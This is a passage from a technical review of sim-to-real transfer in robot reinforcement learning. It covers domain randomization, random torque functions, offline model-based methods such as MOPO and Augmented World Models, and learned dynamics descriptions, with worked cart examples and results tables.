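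Adding sensor noise and delays to the random forces made the memoryless policies worse on the real arm, although Peng and colleagues had found sensor noise essential. Valassakis and colleagues suspect that their noise ranges needed more tuning. Across their experiments, each extra randomized quantity needed more work before it helped.

### Whether memory helps

In the eight comparisons on reaching and pushing, the policy with memory did worse on the real arm than the policy without it seven times and tied once. Memory should have helped, and Chen and colleagues' guarantee for domain randomization depends on it.

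Valassakis and colleagues offer two explanations. The episodes may have been too short for a policy to learn much about its environment, since the arm made only ten decisions per second. The networks and training settings may also have needed more careful tuning.

The simulated results suggest that the policies failed for more than one reason. In pushing, the randomized policies with memory succeeded only a third of the time in simulation, so they had never properly learned the task. Chen and colleagues' theory assumes that training finds the best policy, which it clearly did not do here. In reaching, the policies with memory learned the task almost perfectly in simulation, but what they learned did not transfer, and they succeeded in at most 29% of real runs.

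Two methods that estimate the dynamics explicitly also did badly. One predicts the simulator's parameters from recent states and actions and passes them to the policy. It never completed the reaching task, and its pushing policy was too dangerous to test fully on the real arm. The other probes the environment for its first ten steps. It succeeded in 5% of real reaching runs and 38% of pushing runs. Valassakis and colleagues point out that different combinations of parameters can produce the same motion, so it may be impossible to recover the parameters from the motion.

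Peng and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about memory, and Valassakis and colleagues had based their recurrent network on Peng's. But Peng's evidence, 25 successes in 28 trials against 8 in 12, is also thin. Later work favours memory more clearly. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026), a review of 232 works, describes a humanoid that walked outdoors without retraining, using a policy that took its past observations and actions as input, and a four-legged robot that adapted to new conditions within a fraction of a second. The Sawyer results are better read as evidence that memory is hard to train well than that it is useless.

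### From random forces to random torque functions

Later work applied random forces to walking robots. *Learning and deploying robust locomotion policies with minimal dynamics randomization* (2024) used them to emulate randomized dynamics, and an extended version of the method also applies a random torque that stays constant for a whole episode.

*HiLo* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2025) adapted this version to a humanoid 1.65 metres tall. Half of the simulated robots received a new random torque at every step, and the other half a constant offset. A humanoid's leg motors respond late because they carry a heavy upper body, so the simulator also blended each new command with the previous one in random proportions. The method took fewer than 20 lines of code and had one setting, the maximum added torque, which was 10% of what the motors could produce. The resulting policy walked on the real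 robot without retraining and withstood pushes.

In simulation, Zhang and colleagues compared this method with full domain randomization by changing link masses, controller settings and outside forces. Full domain randomization was robust to both small and large changes, while this method was robust mainly to moderate ones. Larger random torques would have made it more robust, but they also made the policy's commands jerkier, and real motors follow jerky commands poorly.

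The joint-torque method of Cha and colleagues replaces the random numbers with random functions. At the start of each episode, the simulator draws random weights for a small neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units. At every step, this network takes in the robot's state and outputs an extra torque for each joint and an extra force on the body. The simulator adds them to what the motors produce:

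total torque = policy's torque + σ · tanh(network(state))

The tanh function keeps its output between −1 and 1, so σ sets the largest possible disturbance. Cha and colleagues set σ to 50 newton-metres for the joints and 80 newtons for the body. The small network is never trained, and the simulator discards its weights when the episode ends.

A random network gives a knee the same push each time it bends the same way, whereas ordinary random force injection gives it unrelated pushes. The network's disturbance therefore behaves like a real change in the robot, such as a stiff joint or a worn gear, and a policy with memory can learn to recognize it. On the cart, a randomly drawn network that computes −0.3 tanh(v/3) would come close to the missing drag.

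Two design choices limit the disturbances. The network has no constant terms, so its output is zero when its input is zero. Cha and colleagues chose this because they assume the simulator matches reality best when the robot is at rest in its default pose. They also left half of the simulated robots undisturbed, which they found necessary for learning a proper gait.

### Tests on a full-sized humanoid

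Cha and colleagues tested the method on TOCABI, a humanoid 1.8 metres tall and weighing about 100 kg. They compared it with domain randomization and with the extended form of random forces. The only parameter they randomized when training their own policies was the delay in the commands.

The policies trained with random torque functions had already done best when the simulated joints had springs. A second simulated test changed the contact with the ground, using soft and uneven terrain and different feet. The robots had to walk for 60 seconds at 0.8 metres per second. All three policies trained with domain randomization fell within 6 seconds. Of the three trained with random forces, one fell at 12 seconds and another at 52. All three trained with random torque functions stayed up, although they averaged only 0.47 metres per second.

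A third test used changes that domain randomization should handle well. Each policy controlled 2,048 simulated robots for 20 seconds, first within the randomization ranges used in training and then with the ranges about 10% wider:

| Training | Success within the ranges | Success in wider ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 94.1% | 89.5% |
| Random forces | 82.3% | 77.9% |
| Random torque functions | 99.7% | 98.4% |

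The simulator also applied sensor noise and pushes in this test. Only the domain-randomized policy had trained with them, which makes the result for random torque functions more striking. But the result may partly reflect a weak baseline. In another test, with joint damping and friction at the top of the randomization ranges, the domain-randomized policies walked at only 0.17 metres per second when the commanded speed was 0.8.

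On the real robot, all three methods worked on an uneven, slippery laboratory floor, with similar errors. The random torque functions were slightly more accurate in forward and sideways speed, and domain randomization was more accurate in turning.

The differences appeared when Cha and colleagues put the robot on a soft gym mat and made it heavier, with new feet that added 3 kg each and extra batteries on the body. Every policy trained with domain randomization fell. Some trained with random forces crossed the mat, while others fell or veered badly. All three seeds trained with random torque functions succeeded. Three seeds on one robot is a small sample, but the result agrees with the simulated tests on soft ground.

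### The cost of wide ranges

A common objection to domain randomization is that wide parameter ranges produce overly conservative policies. The policy has to perform reasonably well under every parameter setting in the range, so it avoids actions that would be disastrous under even one of them.

The cart example shows how this happens. Suppose the cart's mass is 0.25, 1 or 4 with equal probability, the same range that Peng and colleagues used for each link. The rule F = 1 − v is perfect at mass 1, but it makes the lightest cart overshoot by more at every step. Among memoryless rules of the form F = k(1 − v), k ≈ 0.37 gives the best average return. At mass 1, this cautious rule takes five steps to close 90% of the gap, while F = 1 − v closes all of it in one. Its ten-step return is −1.69 instead of 0.

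If the masses are 0.9, 1 and 1.1 instead, the best k is exactly 1. The policy loses nothing at mass 1 and at most 0.13 at the other two.

Memory reduces the performance lost by randomizing the mass. When the mass can be 0.25, 1 or 4, a policy that can calculate it after the first push does best to start with a gentle force of 0.25 and then push exactly as hard as it needs to. The policy is therefore cautious for one step instead of the whole episode, and its return at mass 1 is −0.75.

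Cha and colleagues measured the effect of the ranges by training domain-randomized policies with three sets of them. Link masses varied in either direction by 20% in the narrow set, 40% in the middle set and 60% in the wide set, with similar changes to most other parameters. The error in forward speed was lowest for the middle set, at 0.20 metres per second, compared with 0.27 for the wide set and 0.35 for the narrow one. The errors in sideways speed and turning hardly differed between the sets.

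The survey *Physical AI* (2026) adds that very wide parameter ranges can make policies cautious without fixing failures on the real machine. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns against drawing each parameter independently, because some combinations could not occur in a real robot and may teach the policy the wrong behaviour.

### Choosing and growing the ranges

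Researchers usually answer the objection by measuring what they can and randomizing only what remains uncertain. He and Xu cite a four-legged robot whose policy transferred only after engineers had improved the simulated motors and then randomized the remaining uncertainty. For anyone with a simulator and little real data, He and Xu suggest following the same order, then using a policy that adapts from its history.

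Recent humanoid projects use much narrower ranges than Peng and colleagues did for most parts of the robot. *OmniH2O* (2024) and *SSR* (2026) are two examples:

| Quantity | Peng and colleagues, arm | *OmniH2O*, humanoid | *SSR*, humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link mass, times default | 0.25–4 | 0.7–1.3 | 0.9–1.1 |
| Controller gains, times default | 0.5–2 | 0.75–1.25 | 0.9–1.1 |
| Friction | 0.1–5 | 0.2–1.1 | 0.2–1.25 |

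The robots and tasks differ, so we can't conclude from these numbers that narrow ranges are better in general. The designers also keep some ranges wide where the real quantity varies a lot. For example, *SSR* adds from −2 to 12.5 kg to the robot's body.

The ranges can also start narrow and widen during training. Automatic domain randomization widens a range whenever the policy performs well enough within it. He and Xu credit this method with extending earlier work on a robot hand to solving a physical Rubik's Cube. *HORIZON* (2026) also widens its ranges only after the policy passes a set of checks. Some of its ranges start within 10% of the nominal value and can grow until the largest value is ten times the smallest.

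Widening the randomization ranges gradually makes training easier. *Multimodal Fusion for Sim2real Transfer in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that large randomization can make training diverge, so it widens the ranges only once the success rate is high enough. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* increased the variation in four parameters of a cart-pole from 0 to 10% over 500 episodes, and rewards rose faster than with the full range from the start. On the real machine, policies trained without randomization could not swing the pole close to upright.

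Widening the range gradually does not by itself keep the policy from being overly cautious. If the cart's masses end up as 0.25, 1 and 4, the best memoryless rule is still k ≈ 0.37, however slowly the range grew. The performance check limits how much performance is lost, because it stops the range from growing once the policy can no longer do well across all of it.

Engineers can also keep the same range of simulator settings and change how often they sample each part of it. Mehta, Diaz and colleagues (2019) found in *Active Domain Randomization* that uniform sampling could produce poor and inconsistent policies. Their method learns to sample the settings where the policy's behaviour differs most from its behaviour in a reference environment. This produced more robust and consistent policies in simulation and on real robots.

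He and Xu conclude that engineers still choose ranges largely by trial and error, although recent systems have begun to use language models to choose them. Many projects also combine the two kinds of perturbation. For example, *OmniClone* (2026) and *CLOT* (2026), which let a person control a humanoid remotely, include random forces alongside randomized masses, friction and delays.

The evidence for these choices is weaker than their popularity suggests. Xie, Da and colleagues noted in *Dynamics Randomization Revisited* that studies of legged robots had disagreed about how much randomized dynamics matter. He and Xu graded 43 claims about transfer from simulation to reality. In 34 of them the comparison isolated the method being tested, but only 3 of those also reported how much the results varied between trials or seeds. They found no independent replication of any of them.

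When a policy fails on the real robot, He and Xu recommend checks that depend on how it fails. If it moves too cautiously, the perturbation ranges may be wider than necessary. If it fails abruptly, they recommend comparing real and simulated trajectories to find effects that the simulator lacks.

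## Random perturbation of a learned dynamics model

Domain randomization and random forces both need a simulator that an engineer can alter. If there are only recordings of one machine running under one set of conditions, an engineer can still train a network to predict how the machine moves, then randomly alter the predictions. Ball and colleagues called this method *Augmented World Models* and believed they were the first to augment dynamics in a learned model. The method adds a few steps to MOPO, an existing offline algorithm.

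### Training a policy on recordings from one environment

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, train a policy on short rollouts in a learned dynamics model and penalize it for going where the model is unreliable. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Train seven networks on the recorded transitions. Each takes a state and an action and outputs a normal distribution over the next state and reward. Keep the five networks with the smallest errors on 1,000 transitions held back from training.
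2. Pick a recorded state and let the current policy choose an action. Pick one of the five networks at random and draw the next state and reward from its prediction.
3. Subtract a penalty from the reward. The penalty is proportional to the largest spread that any of the networks predicts.
4. Continue from the predicted state, usually for one or five steps in total, and store the generated transitions.
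5. Update the policy with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm, on batches that are 5% recorded and 95% generated. Return to step 2.

The penalized reward is

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a)

where u is the largest predicted spread and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the model predicts a reward of −0.1 for one action, with a spread of 0.5, and −0.3 for another, with a spread of 0.05. At λ = 1, the penalized rewards are −0.6 and −0.35, so training favours the second action although its predicted reward is lower.

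Yu and colleagues prove a guarantee for this penalty. If the model's dynamics replace the real ones for a single step, the expected return changes by at most an amount proportional to the model's error at that step. Adding up these changes limits how far the return in the model can differ from the real return. If u is at least as large as the error everywhere and λ is large enough, the penalized return in the model never exceeds the real return. It follows that the trained policy π̂ satisfies

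η(π̂) ≥ η(π) − 2λε(π)

for every policy π. Here η is the real expected return, and ε(π) is the total uncertainty along the trajectories that π produces in the model, with later steps counting less. The trained policy is therefore nearly as good as any policy that stays where the model is accurate.

In practice, the guarantee does not strictly apply, because the networks' predicted spread is only an estimate of their error. It also covers only the environment that produced the recordings, so it does not extend to a heavier machine.

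The penalty mattered most when the task required new behaviour. Yu and colleagues took recordings of a simulated cheetah learning to run and changed the reward so that the cheetah also had to jump. MOPO's average return over six seeds was 4,017, compared with 1,809 for the best recorded episode. Without the penalty, the average fell to −981 and returns varied greatly between seeds. On an ordinary running dataset, the average was about 6,400 with or without the penalty.

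MOPO had a limited ability to generalize beyond its data. From recordings of an ant learning to run straight ahead, it learned a policy for running at an angle of 30 degrees that achieved a higher return than the best recorded episode. When the angle was 60 degrees, the learned policy's return was less than half that of the best recorded episode.

Later work cast doubt on model errors as the reason the penalty helps. In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) replaced the learned model with the exact dynamics and kept everything else the same. This removed the penalty, since the exact dynamics have no errors. If model errors were the main problem, performance should have improved, but MOPO failed in most environments.

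Sims and colleagues trace the failure to the short rollouts. Some states can appear only at the last step of a rollout, so no stored transition starts from them. The algorithm still uses its value estimates for these states to train the Q-function at earlier states, and nothing corrects those estimates. The policy learns to seek out states with overestimated values, and the errors spread. In failing runs, the Q-values implied rewards of around 100 million, but the actual rewards stayed below 10.

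They conclude that the penalty works mainly by offsetting this problem. Augmented World Models use the same penalty and short rollouts, so they probably have the same problem. Altering a predicted next state could even make it worse, because there may be no stored transition that starts from the altered state.

### Three ways to scale a transition

Augmented World Models keep MOPO's procedure but alter each transition just before the policy trains on it. For every transition, the algorithm draws a list of random factors z, one for each component of the state, between 0.5 and 1.5. Ball and colleagues compared three ways of applying them. The example column shows a state of 2.0, a predicted next state of 2.4 and a factor of 1.5:

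| What z multiplies | State used in training | Next state used in training | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both states | z ⊙ s | z ⊙ s′ | 3.0 → 3.6 |
| The next state only | s | z ⊙ s′ | 2.0 → 3.6 |
| The change only | s | s + z ⊙ (s′ − s) | 2.0 → 2.6 |

The symbol ⊙ means that each component of the state is multiplied by its own factor.

Scaling both states is close to changing the units of measurement, so it mostly varies what the policy observes. Scaling only the next state varies the dynamics, but the effect depends on how large the state is. In the example, it turns an increase of 0.4 into one of 1.6. If the state were 20.0 and the next state 20.4, the same factor would turn the same increase into one of 10.6, and a factor of 0.5 would turn it into a decrease.

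Scaling the change avoids this problem. The increase of 0.4 becomes 0.6 whether the state is 2 or 20. For the cart on its track, the change in velocity is F/m, so a factor z has the same effect as a mass of 1/z. Factors between 0.5 and 1.5 therefore cover masses from 0.67 to 2.

Ball and colleagues tested the three versions on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, with its mass and joint damping changed. The policy did not yet receive z as an input. Scaling both states did worse than plain MOPO, scaling only the next state did better, and scaling the change between states did best, so they used that version from then on.

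None of the three formulas changes the reward, which is still calculated from the original transition. For the cart, this removes all the benefit of augmentation. A force of F = 1 − v takes the unscaled cart exactly to its target, so the transition has the maximum reward of 0, however z then changes the next velocity. The policy F = 1 − v is therefore optimal for every z, and training never teaches the policy to push a heavier cart harder. An engineer who knows the reward function can avoid this by recalculating the reward from the scaled next state.

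The unaltered rewards seem to matter less for running robots, where any speed lost in one step also lowers later rewards. Ball and colleagues checked this with a version of the method that uses the true factors, which they could calculate because they had simulators for both robots. In an experiment with three seeds, they increased HalfCheetah's mass and damping to 1.5 times their usual values but kept the rewards from the original robot. The resulting policy outperformed both a policy trained without augmentation and one trained directly on the modified robot for 100,000 steps. It may have outperformed the second because the original robot is easier to move and so explored more.

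### Estimating the factors during deployment

In the full method, the policy receives z as an extra input during training. If the engineer recalculates the rewards, the cart's policy can then learn the rule F = (1 − v)/z, which is exact for every mass in the range. Nobody supplies z once the policy is running on a new machine, so the algorithm estimates it:

1. Set every factor to 1, which stands for unchanged dynamics.
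2. After each step, record the state and the change that followed.
3. Fit a linear model to these records that predicts the change from the state alone.
4. Use the linear model to predict the change from the current state, and divide it by the change that the original dynamics model predicts.
5. Give the policy this ratio as its new z, and return to step 2.

The procedure needs no rewards and does not retrain the policy, so it still counts as zero-shot transfer. It amounts to the calculation the policy used to infer the cart's mass after one push. On a cart of mass 1.5, the policy initially applies a force F = 1 − v, and the velocity changes by (1 − v)/1.5 at each step. The model trained at mass 1 predicts a change of 1 − v. The ratio of the actual change to the predicted change is 1/1.5, or about 0.67.

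In the experiments, the policy could adapt only slightly. Ball and colleagues used the estimate only after 300 steps and limited it to between 0.93 and 1.07, although the training factors ranged from 0.5 to 1.5. With those limits, the cart's policy would receive 0.93 instead of 0.67 and push with a force of 1.08(1 − v) instead of 1.5(1 − v). Some limit is sensible because the ratio can become very large when the predicted change is close to zero, but with a limit this tight, most of any improvement has to come from the training.

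### Results under changed dynamics

The main tests used D4RL, a public collection of recordings from simulated robots. Its "random" data come from an untrained policy and its "medium" data from a partly trained one. The "mixed" data are the replay buffer of a training run, and the "medium-expert" data usually combine recordings from a partly trained and a fully trained policy.

Ball and colleagues trained on each dataset and then changed the robot's mass and damping. They tested HalfCheetah under 49 combinations, with each quantity between 0.25 and 1.75 times its usual value. They tested Walker2d, an upright two-legged walker, under 25 combinations between 0.5 and 1.5. The table gives the average return over all combinations and five seeds:

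| Robot | Training data | MOPO | Augmented World Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Random | 2,303 | 2,818 |
| HalfCheetah | Medium | 2,954 | 2,967 |
| HalfCheetah | Mixed | 3,447 | 3,948 |
| HalfCheetah | Medium-expert | 1,590 | 2,885 |
| Walker2d | Random | 569 | 706 |
| Walker2d | Medium | 1,477 | 1,614 |
| Walker2d | Mixed | 946 | 1,317 |
| Walker2d | Medium-expert | 1,062 | 2,521 |

Augmentation raised the average in every row, and Ball and colleagues report a statistically significant gain in five of the eight. The gains were by far the largest on medium-expert data, while HalfCheetah on medium data showed almost no gain. Yu and colleagues had already found that MOPO does less well on medium data, and they suspected that the recorded actions were too similar for the model to generalize. A poor model would also limit how much scaling its predictions can help.

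Even the larger gains recovered only part of the lost performance. MOPO trained on mixed data had a return of about 6,400 on the unmodified HalfCheetah but averaged 3,447 across the 49 combinations, and augmentation recovered about a sixth of the difference. Some of the loss may be unavoidable under any policy.

The augmented policies were also trained for 900 epochs in the comparison, and MOPO for only 400. Ball and colleagues note that training with z as an input takes longer to converge. They do not report whether MOPO would have improved if trained for as long.

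They also tried changes other than mass and damping on HalfCheetah and on Ant, a four-legged robot. Here they separated the effect of training from the effect of the estimate by also testing each augmented policy with every factor fixed at 1:

| Change to the robot | MOPO | Augmented, factors fixed at 1 | Augmented, factors estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, mass and damping | 1,634 | 1,715 | 1,804 |
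| Ant, one crippled leg | 1,370 | 1,572 | 1,680 |
| Ant, two crippled legs | 700 | 697 | 795 |
| HalfCheetah, one larger body part | 4,891 | 5,194 | 4,968 |
| HalfCheetah, one smaller body part | 5,151 | 5,488 | 5,263 |

The crippled ant is the most interesting case, because losing the use of a leg is more than a small change in a physical quantity. With one crippled leg, MOPO's policy flipped the ant over, while the augmented policy kept it running. With two crippled legs, augmented training alone made no difference, and all of the gain came from the estimate.

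The HalfCheetah changes made the foot, leg, thigh, torso or head 25% wider and heavier, or 25% narrower and lighter. On these changes, the estimated factors gave lower returns than fixing every factor at 1, although both versions beat MOPO. Ball and colleagues suggest that scaling may not be able to reproduce these changes, or that a linear model may be too simple to estimate them.

In the middle column, where the factor is 1, these policies beat MOPO in four of the five tests. This is surprising because a factor of 1 stands for unchanged dynamics, so a perfectly trained policy would respond as if it had never trained on altered data. A likely explanation is that neural networks generalize between similar inputs, so training at factors of 0.8 and 1.2 also shapes what the policy does at 1, and may make it less dependent on the exact dynamics.

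The estimate can also help when conditions change partway through an episode. In one test, run with 20 seeds, HalfCheetah ran normally for 500 steps, then became lighter and less damped. MOPO's policy kept applying the same forces and made the robot fall forward. The augmented policy also did worse at first, but once the estimate had adjusted to the change, it received more reward per step than before.

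### What scaling cannot produce

Scaling cannot slow a coasting cart, because the predicted change in velocity is zero. It also cannot reproduce a cart holding its speed against drag. If drag removes a quarter of the velocity at each step, holding a velocity of 1 takes a force of 0.25. The drag-free model predicts that this force will raise the velocity by 0.25, but the real velocity doesn't change. Matching this would take a factor of 0, which is outside the range of 0.5 to 1.5.

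Scaling also produces some motions that no real machine could make, because each component of the state has its own factor. Suppose the cart's state included its position, which increases by the velocity at each step. A factor of 1.5 for the position and 1 for the velocity would describe a cart that has a velocity of 1 but travels 1.5 units per step, which no change of mass or drag could cause. The policy therefore trains partly on impossible robots and never encounters some possible ones.

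Ball and colleagues suggest that future work could use more complex augmentations designed for a particular problem. For example, an engineer who suspects drag could subtract a random fraction of the velocity from every prediction. Random scaling is appealing, however, because it requires no such knowledge.

### Describing the dynamics and varying them

Augmented World Models vary the dynamics in the training data and also give the policy a description of the current dynamics. Either technique can be used without the other.

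A description of the dynamics alone would not help an engineer whose recordings all come from a cart of mass 1. The policy's extra input would be 1 throughout training, so the policy could not learn how to respond to a mass of 0.67. Training on varied dynamics without a description does help, but a memoryless policy must then use one compromise behaviour for all of them.

Most research on learned descriptions starts with varied training data. Lee, Seo and colleagues (2020), in *Context-aware Dynamics Model for Generalization in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, train in a simulator that draws new physical parameters for each episode. An *encoder*, a network that compresses its input into a few numbers, turns the most recent actions and changes of state into a description of the current dynamics. A second network uses this description to predict the next state, and a third uses it to work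 backwards from the next state to the current one. Training minimizes

forward prediction error + β × backward prediction error

averaged over several future steps, where β sets the weight of the backward predictions.

For the cart, predicting the next velocity, v + F/m, requires the mass, and so does recovering the previous one, v′ − F/m. An encoder that helps with both tasks must capture something equivalent to the mass without being given its value. Lee and colleagues add that the backward task makes the encoder less likely to fit only the forward dynamics of the training environments.

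They mostly used the model for planning. At every step, the planner tries many sequences of actions in the model, carries out the start of a promising one, and plans again. The tests used parameters outside the training range, either moderately or extremely so. These are the average returns on HalfCheetah over five runs, for an ensemble of dynamics models with and without the description:

| Test conditions | Without description | With description |
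|---|---|---|
| Training range | 4,347 | 8,264 |
| Moderately outside | 2,020 | 7,087 |
| Extremely outside | 1,422 | 4,662 |

The description nearly doubled the return within the training range and increased it by a larger factor outside that range. Under moderate changes, the ensemble kept 86% of its training return with the description and 46% without it.

The gains were smaller when Lee and colleagues gave the same description to an ordinary policy instead of a planner. Under moderate changes to HalfCheetah, the average return rose from 808 to 1,224, but both standard deviations across runs were above 550. On CartPole, the policy without a description already scored close to perfect.

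Giving a network its recent history without a separate encoder had mixed effects. It lowered the return of a simple dynamics model on HalfCheetah from 1,027 to 761 under moderate changes, but greatly improved an ordinary policy on the pendulum. As with the recurrent policies on the Sawyer arm, access to the history did not ensure that a network learned to use it well.

### Descriptions learned from recordings

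Lee and colleagues rely on a simulator, but a policy can also learn from recordings how to use a description of the dynamics, provided the recordings come from several environments. *TEA* (Ormancı, Swazinna and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Trajectory Encoding Augmentation, which augments the state with such a description and does not change the dynamics.

Ormancı and colleagues trained a controller on the standard CartPole task and used it to record data from five versions with different pole lengths and cart masses. An *autoencoder*, a network trained to compress its input and then reconstruct it, reduced each sequence of 16 states and the actions between them to four numbers. For each environment, they averaged these numbers over five sequences and attached the four averages to every recorded state. They then trained one policy offline on all the data.

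They tested the policy on ten new combinations of pole length and cart mass. Over 100 seeds, the average return was 63.7 with the descriptions and 48.7 without them. The return roughly doubled in two environments, from about 36 to 72, but rose by less than half a point in two others. Both averages are low, since a perfect episode has a return of 500.

This test is less demanding than it may seem, because the new environments came from the same ranges as the five training environments and contained no new kind of change. The policy also needs five short sequences collected from each new environment before it can start. Still, the result suggests that recordings from even a few environments can teach a policy to use a description. An engineer with recordings from only one environment would need augmentation to achieve this.

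### Organizing the descriptions

When the dynamics are unfamiliar, the policy receives an unfamiliar description of them. It is more likely to respond reasonably if the description is close to those of similar dynamics. In *Dynamics Are Learned, Not Told*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) train an encoder to give similar dynamics similar descriptions, and call the result *latent dynamics geometry*.

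They train in a simulator that randomizes mass, joint damping, motor strength and, for some robots, friction. The encoder turns the last 50 steps into three to five numbers. Part of its training is to help predict the next state, as in Lee and colleagues' method. The other part is a *contrastive loss*, which compares the descriptions of different stretches of motion. For two stretches i and j recorded under the same dynamics, the loss is

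−log [ exp(sim(e_i, e_j)/τ) / Σ_k≠i exp(sim(e_i, e_k)/τ) ]

where e_i is the description of stretch i, sim measures how similar two descriptions are, and the constant τ controls how strongly differences in similarity count. The sum runs over all other stretches in the batch. Suppose there are three of them, one with the same dynamics as i and two with different dynamics, and τ is 1. If all three descriptions are equally similar to e_i, the loss is 1.10. If the matching one has a similarity of 1 and the others 0, the loss falls to 0.55. The encoder never receives the mass or damping, but the algorithm needs to know which stretches share the same dynamics.

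Xu and colleagues also derive an upper bound on how much return the policy loses under new dynamics. The bound rises with the encoder's sensitivity, which is how much the description changes when the motion changes slightly. They show that the contrastive loss limits this sensitivity if different dynamics sometimes produce overlapping motions.

But low sensitivity alone was not enough in their experiments. When they replaced the contrastive loss with a standard technique that limits sensitivity directly, Ant's return at 2.2 times the usual damping was 2,612, compared with 4,789 for the contrastive loss. They think the contrastive loss did better because it also spreads different dynamics apart in an orderly way.

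The tests under changed mass and damping are hard to interpret. The paper says that training did not vary the tested quantities, but it also says that training varied both mass and damping for all policies. If training did vary them, a mass of half the usual value was within the training range, and damping values of 0.3 and 2.2 were only slightly outside a range of 0.5 to 2. Walker2d's return of more than 5,300 at both damping values would then be evidence of good performance near the training range, not of robustness to unmodelled variation.

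A clearer test disabled one joint partway through the episode, which no setting of the randomized parameters reproduces. The table compares average returns after the failure for three methods that all trained on randomized dynamics. One gave the policy no description. Another was Rapid Motor Adaptation, an earlier method that compresses the simulator's true parameters into a short code and trains an encoder to estimate the code from recent motion:

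| Robot | No description | Rapid Motor Adaptation | Latent dynamics geometry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 182 | 394 | 596 |
| Walker2d | 739 | 292 | 952 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,593 | 2,862 | 2,071 |
| Ant | 1,533 | 72 | 1,003 |

Latent dynamics geometry did best on two robots. On Ant, the policy without a description did best and Rapid Motor Adaptation failed almost completely, so a misleading description can evidently be worse than none. On HalfCheetah, Rapid Motor Adaptation had the highest return, and Xu and colleagues suspect that their smoother descriptions prevented the fast reactions that running requires.

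In another experiment, they varied mass during training but kept damping fixed. The encoder still arranged unfamiliar damping values in the right order, apparently because extra damping and extra mass both resist motion. This worked only when the quantities that were varied in training affected the motion strongly enough. The experiment tested only the encoder's descriptions, not whether the policy responded to them correctly.

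Some researchers now handle changes beyond the training range by collecting new data instead of relying on a description. In *Beyond Domain Randomization*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) adapt a learned dynamics model to a two-legged robot's operating conditions, then use the model to adapt the policy. They report competitive results with a payload of 80% of the robot's weight and on an oiled surface. This is not zero-shot transfer, because the policy adapts to data from the new conditions.

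## Generating more experience of the dynamics already recorded

Augmented World Models alter a learned model's predictions on purpose. Most work on synthetic experience aims instead to produce data that follow the recorded dynamics as closely as possible.

Suppose an engineer has 1,000 recorded steps from a cart of mass 1. A good generator can add a million more, including combinations of velocity and force missing from the recordings, but they all still follow v′ = v + F. A policy trained on any amount of this data will at best learn F = 1 − v, the rule that did badly on the cart with drag.

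Extra data of this kind can still help indirectly. If the recorded velocities are all below 1, the policy's response at 1.5 is little more than a guess, and the cart may well reach that velocity when the physics changes. Generated experience can improve the response if the generator is accurate at 1.5.

New dynamics appear only if someone alters the data or the generator makes mistakes. A model that underestimates the effect of every push by 5% describes a cart of mass 1.05, so some errors amount to accidental augmentation. But these errors tend to be largest where recordings are sparse, which may not be where the real machine differs. If the generator uses a different network at each step, the errors change too, so a policy with memory can't learn to recognize them.

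The main experiments with these generators tested each policy on the same simulated robot that produced its data. They show whether generated data can supplement or replace recorded data, but they don't test whether the policy can handle new physics.

### One-step models with short rollouts

The idea goes back to Dyna, which Richard Sutton introduced in 1990. After each real step, a Dyna program updates its Q-function and its model of the environment. It then picks some earlier states and actions, looks up their predicted results in the model, and updates the Q-function from those too. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996) compared Dyna with Q-learning, which learns only from real steps. Dyna found the best policy after 62,000 steps of experience and Q-learning after 531,000, but Dyna did about six times as much computation.

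Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, developed a version for neural networks and continuous control, called Model-Based Policy Optimization (MBPO). It uses the same kind of ensemble and short rollouts as MOPO, but it keeps collecting real data:

1. Run the current policy in the real environment and store the transitions in a replay buffer.
2. Periodically retrain the ensemble on the buffer.
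3. Generate rollouts of k steps from stored states with the current policy.
4. Update the policy 20 to 40 times per real step with soft actor-critic, using the generated transitions, and return to step 1.

Because rollouts start from stored states, the model doesn't have to predict an entire 1,000-step task. The generated data also reflect the current policy's actions, while much of the buffer comes from older versions. Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues (2024), in *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself*, give this as one reason such rollouts speed up learning.

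MBPO learned as much on a simulated ant in 300,000 real steps as soft actor-critic alone did in 3 million. Janner and colleagues ran soft actor-critic with a similarly high number of updates per real step but no generated data. It learned only slightly faster than usual, so most of MBPO's advantage came from the model.

They also derived a bound that helps to explain how long the rollouts should be:

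η(π) ≥ η_branch(π) − 2r_max [γ^(k+1) ε_π / (1 − γ)² + γ^k ε_π / (1 − γ) + k ε_m / (1 − γ)]

Here η is the real expected return, η_branch is the return calculated with k-step rollouts in the model, and r_max is the largest possible reward. The policy shift ε_π measures how far the current policy has moved from the one that collected the data, and ε_m is the model's one-step error under the current policy. Longer rollouts reduce the loss due to old data but add model error.

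Subtracting the bound at k from the bound at k + 1 shows that one more step improves the guarantee as long as γ^k ε_π is larger than ε_m. With γ = 0.99 and a model error nine tenths the size of the policy shift, the best length is 11 steps. If the model error is at least as large as the policy shift, the best length is 0.

An earlier version of the bound assumes nothing about how well the model predicts the results of a new policy, so it replaces ε_m with the larger quantity ε_m + 2ε_π. Under that version, an extra rollout step never helps, so the best choice is not to use the model at all. Janner and colleagues therefore measured the model's error as the policy changed. The error grew more slowly when the model had more training data, which is their justification for using short rollouts.

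In practice, rollouts of even one step gave much of the benefit. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the best schedule increased the rollout length from 1 to 15 steps during training, but a fixed length of 1 did nearly as well. The model was accurate enough for rollouts of 200 steps, but policies trained on them performed worse than those trained on short rollouts. Rollouts of 500 steps were too inaccurate for effective learning.

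### How prediction errors compound

In a rollout, errors carry over from each prediction to the next. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a bound on the result. If the model's error in a single step is at most ε, then after k steps the error is at most

ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(k−1))

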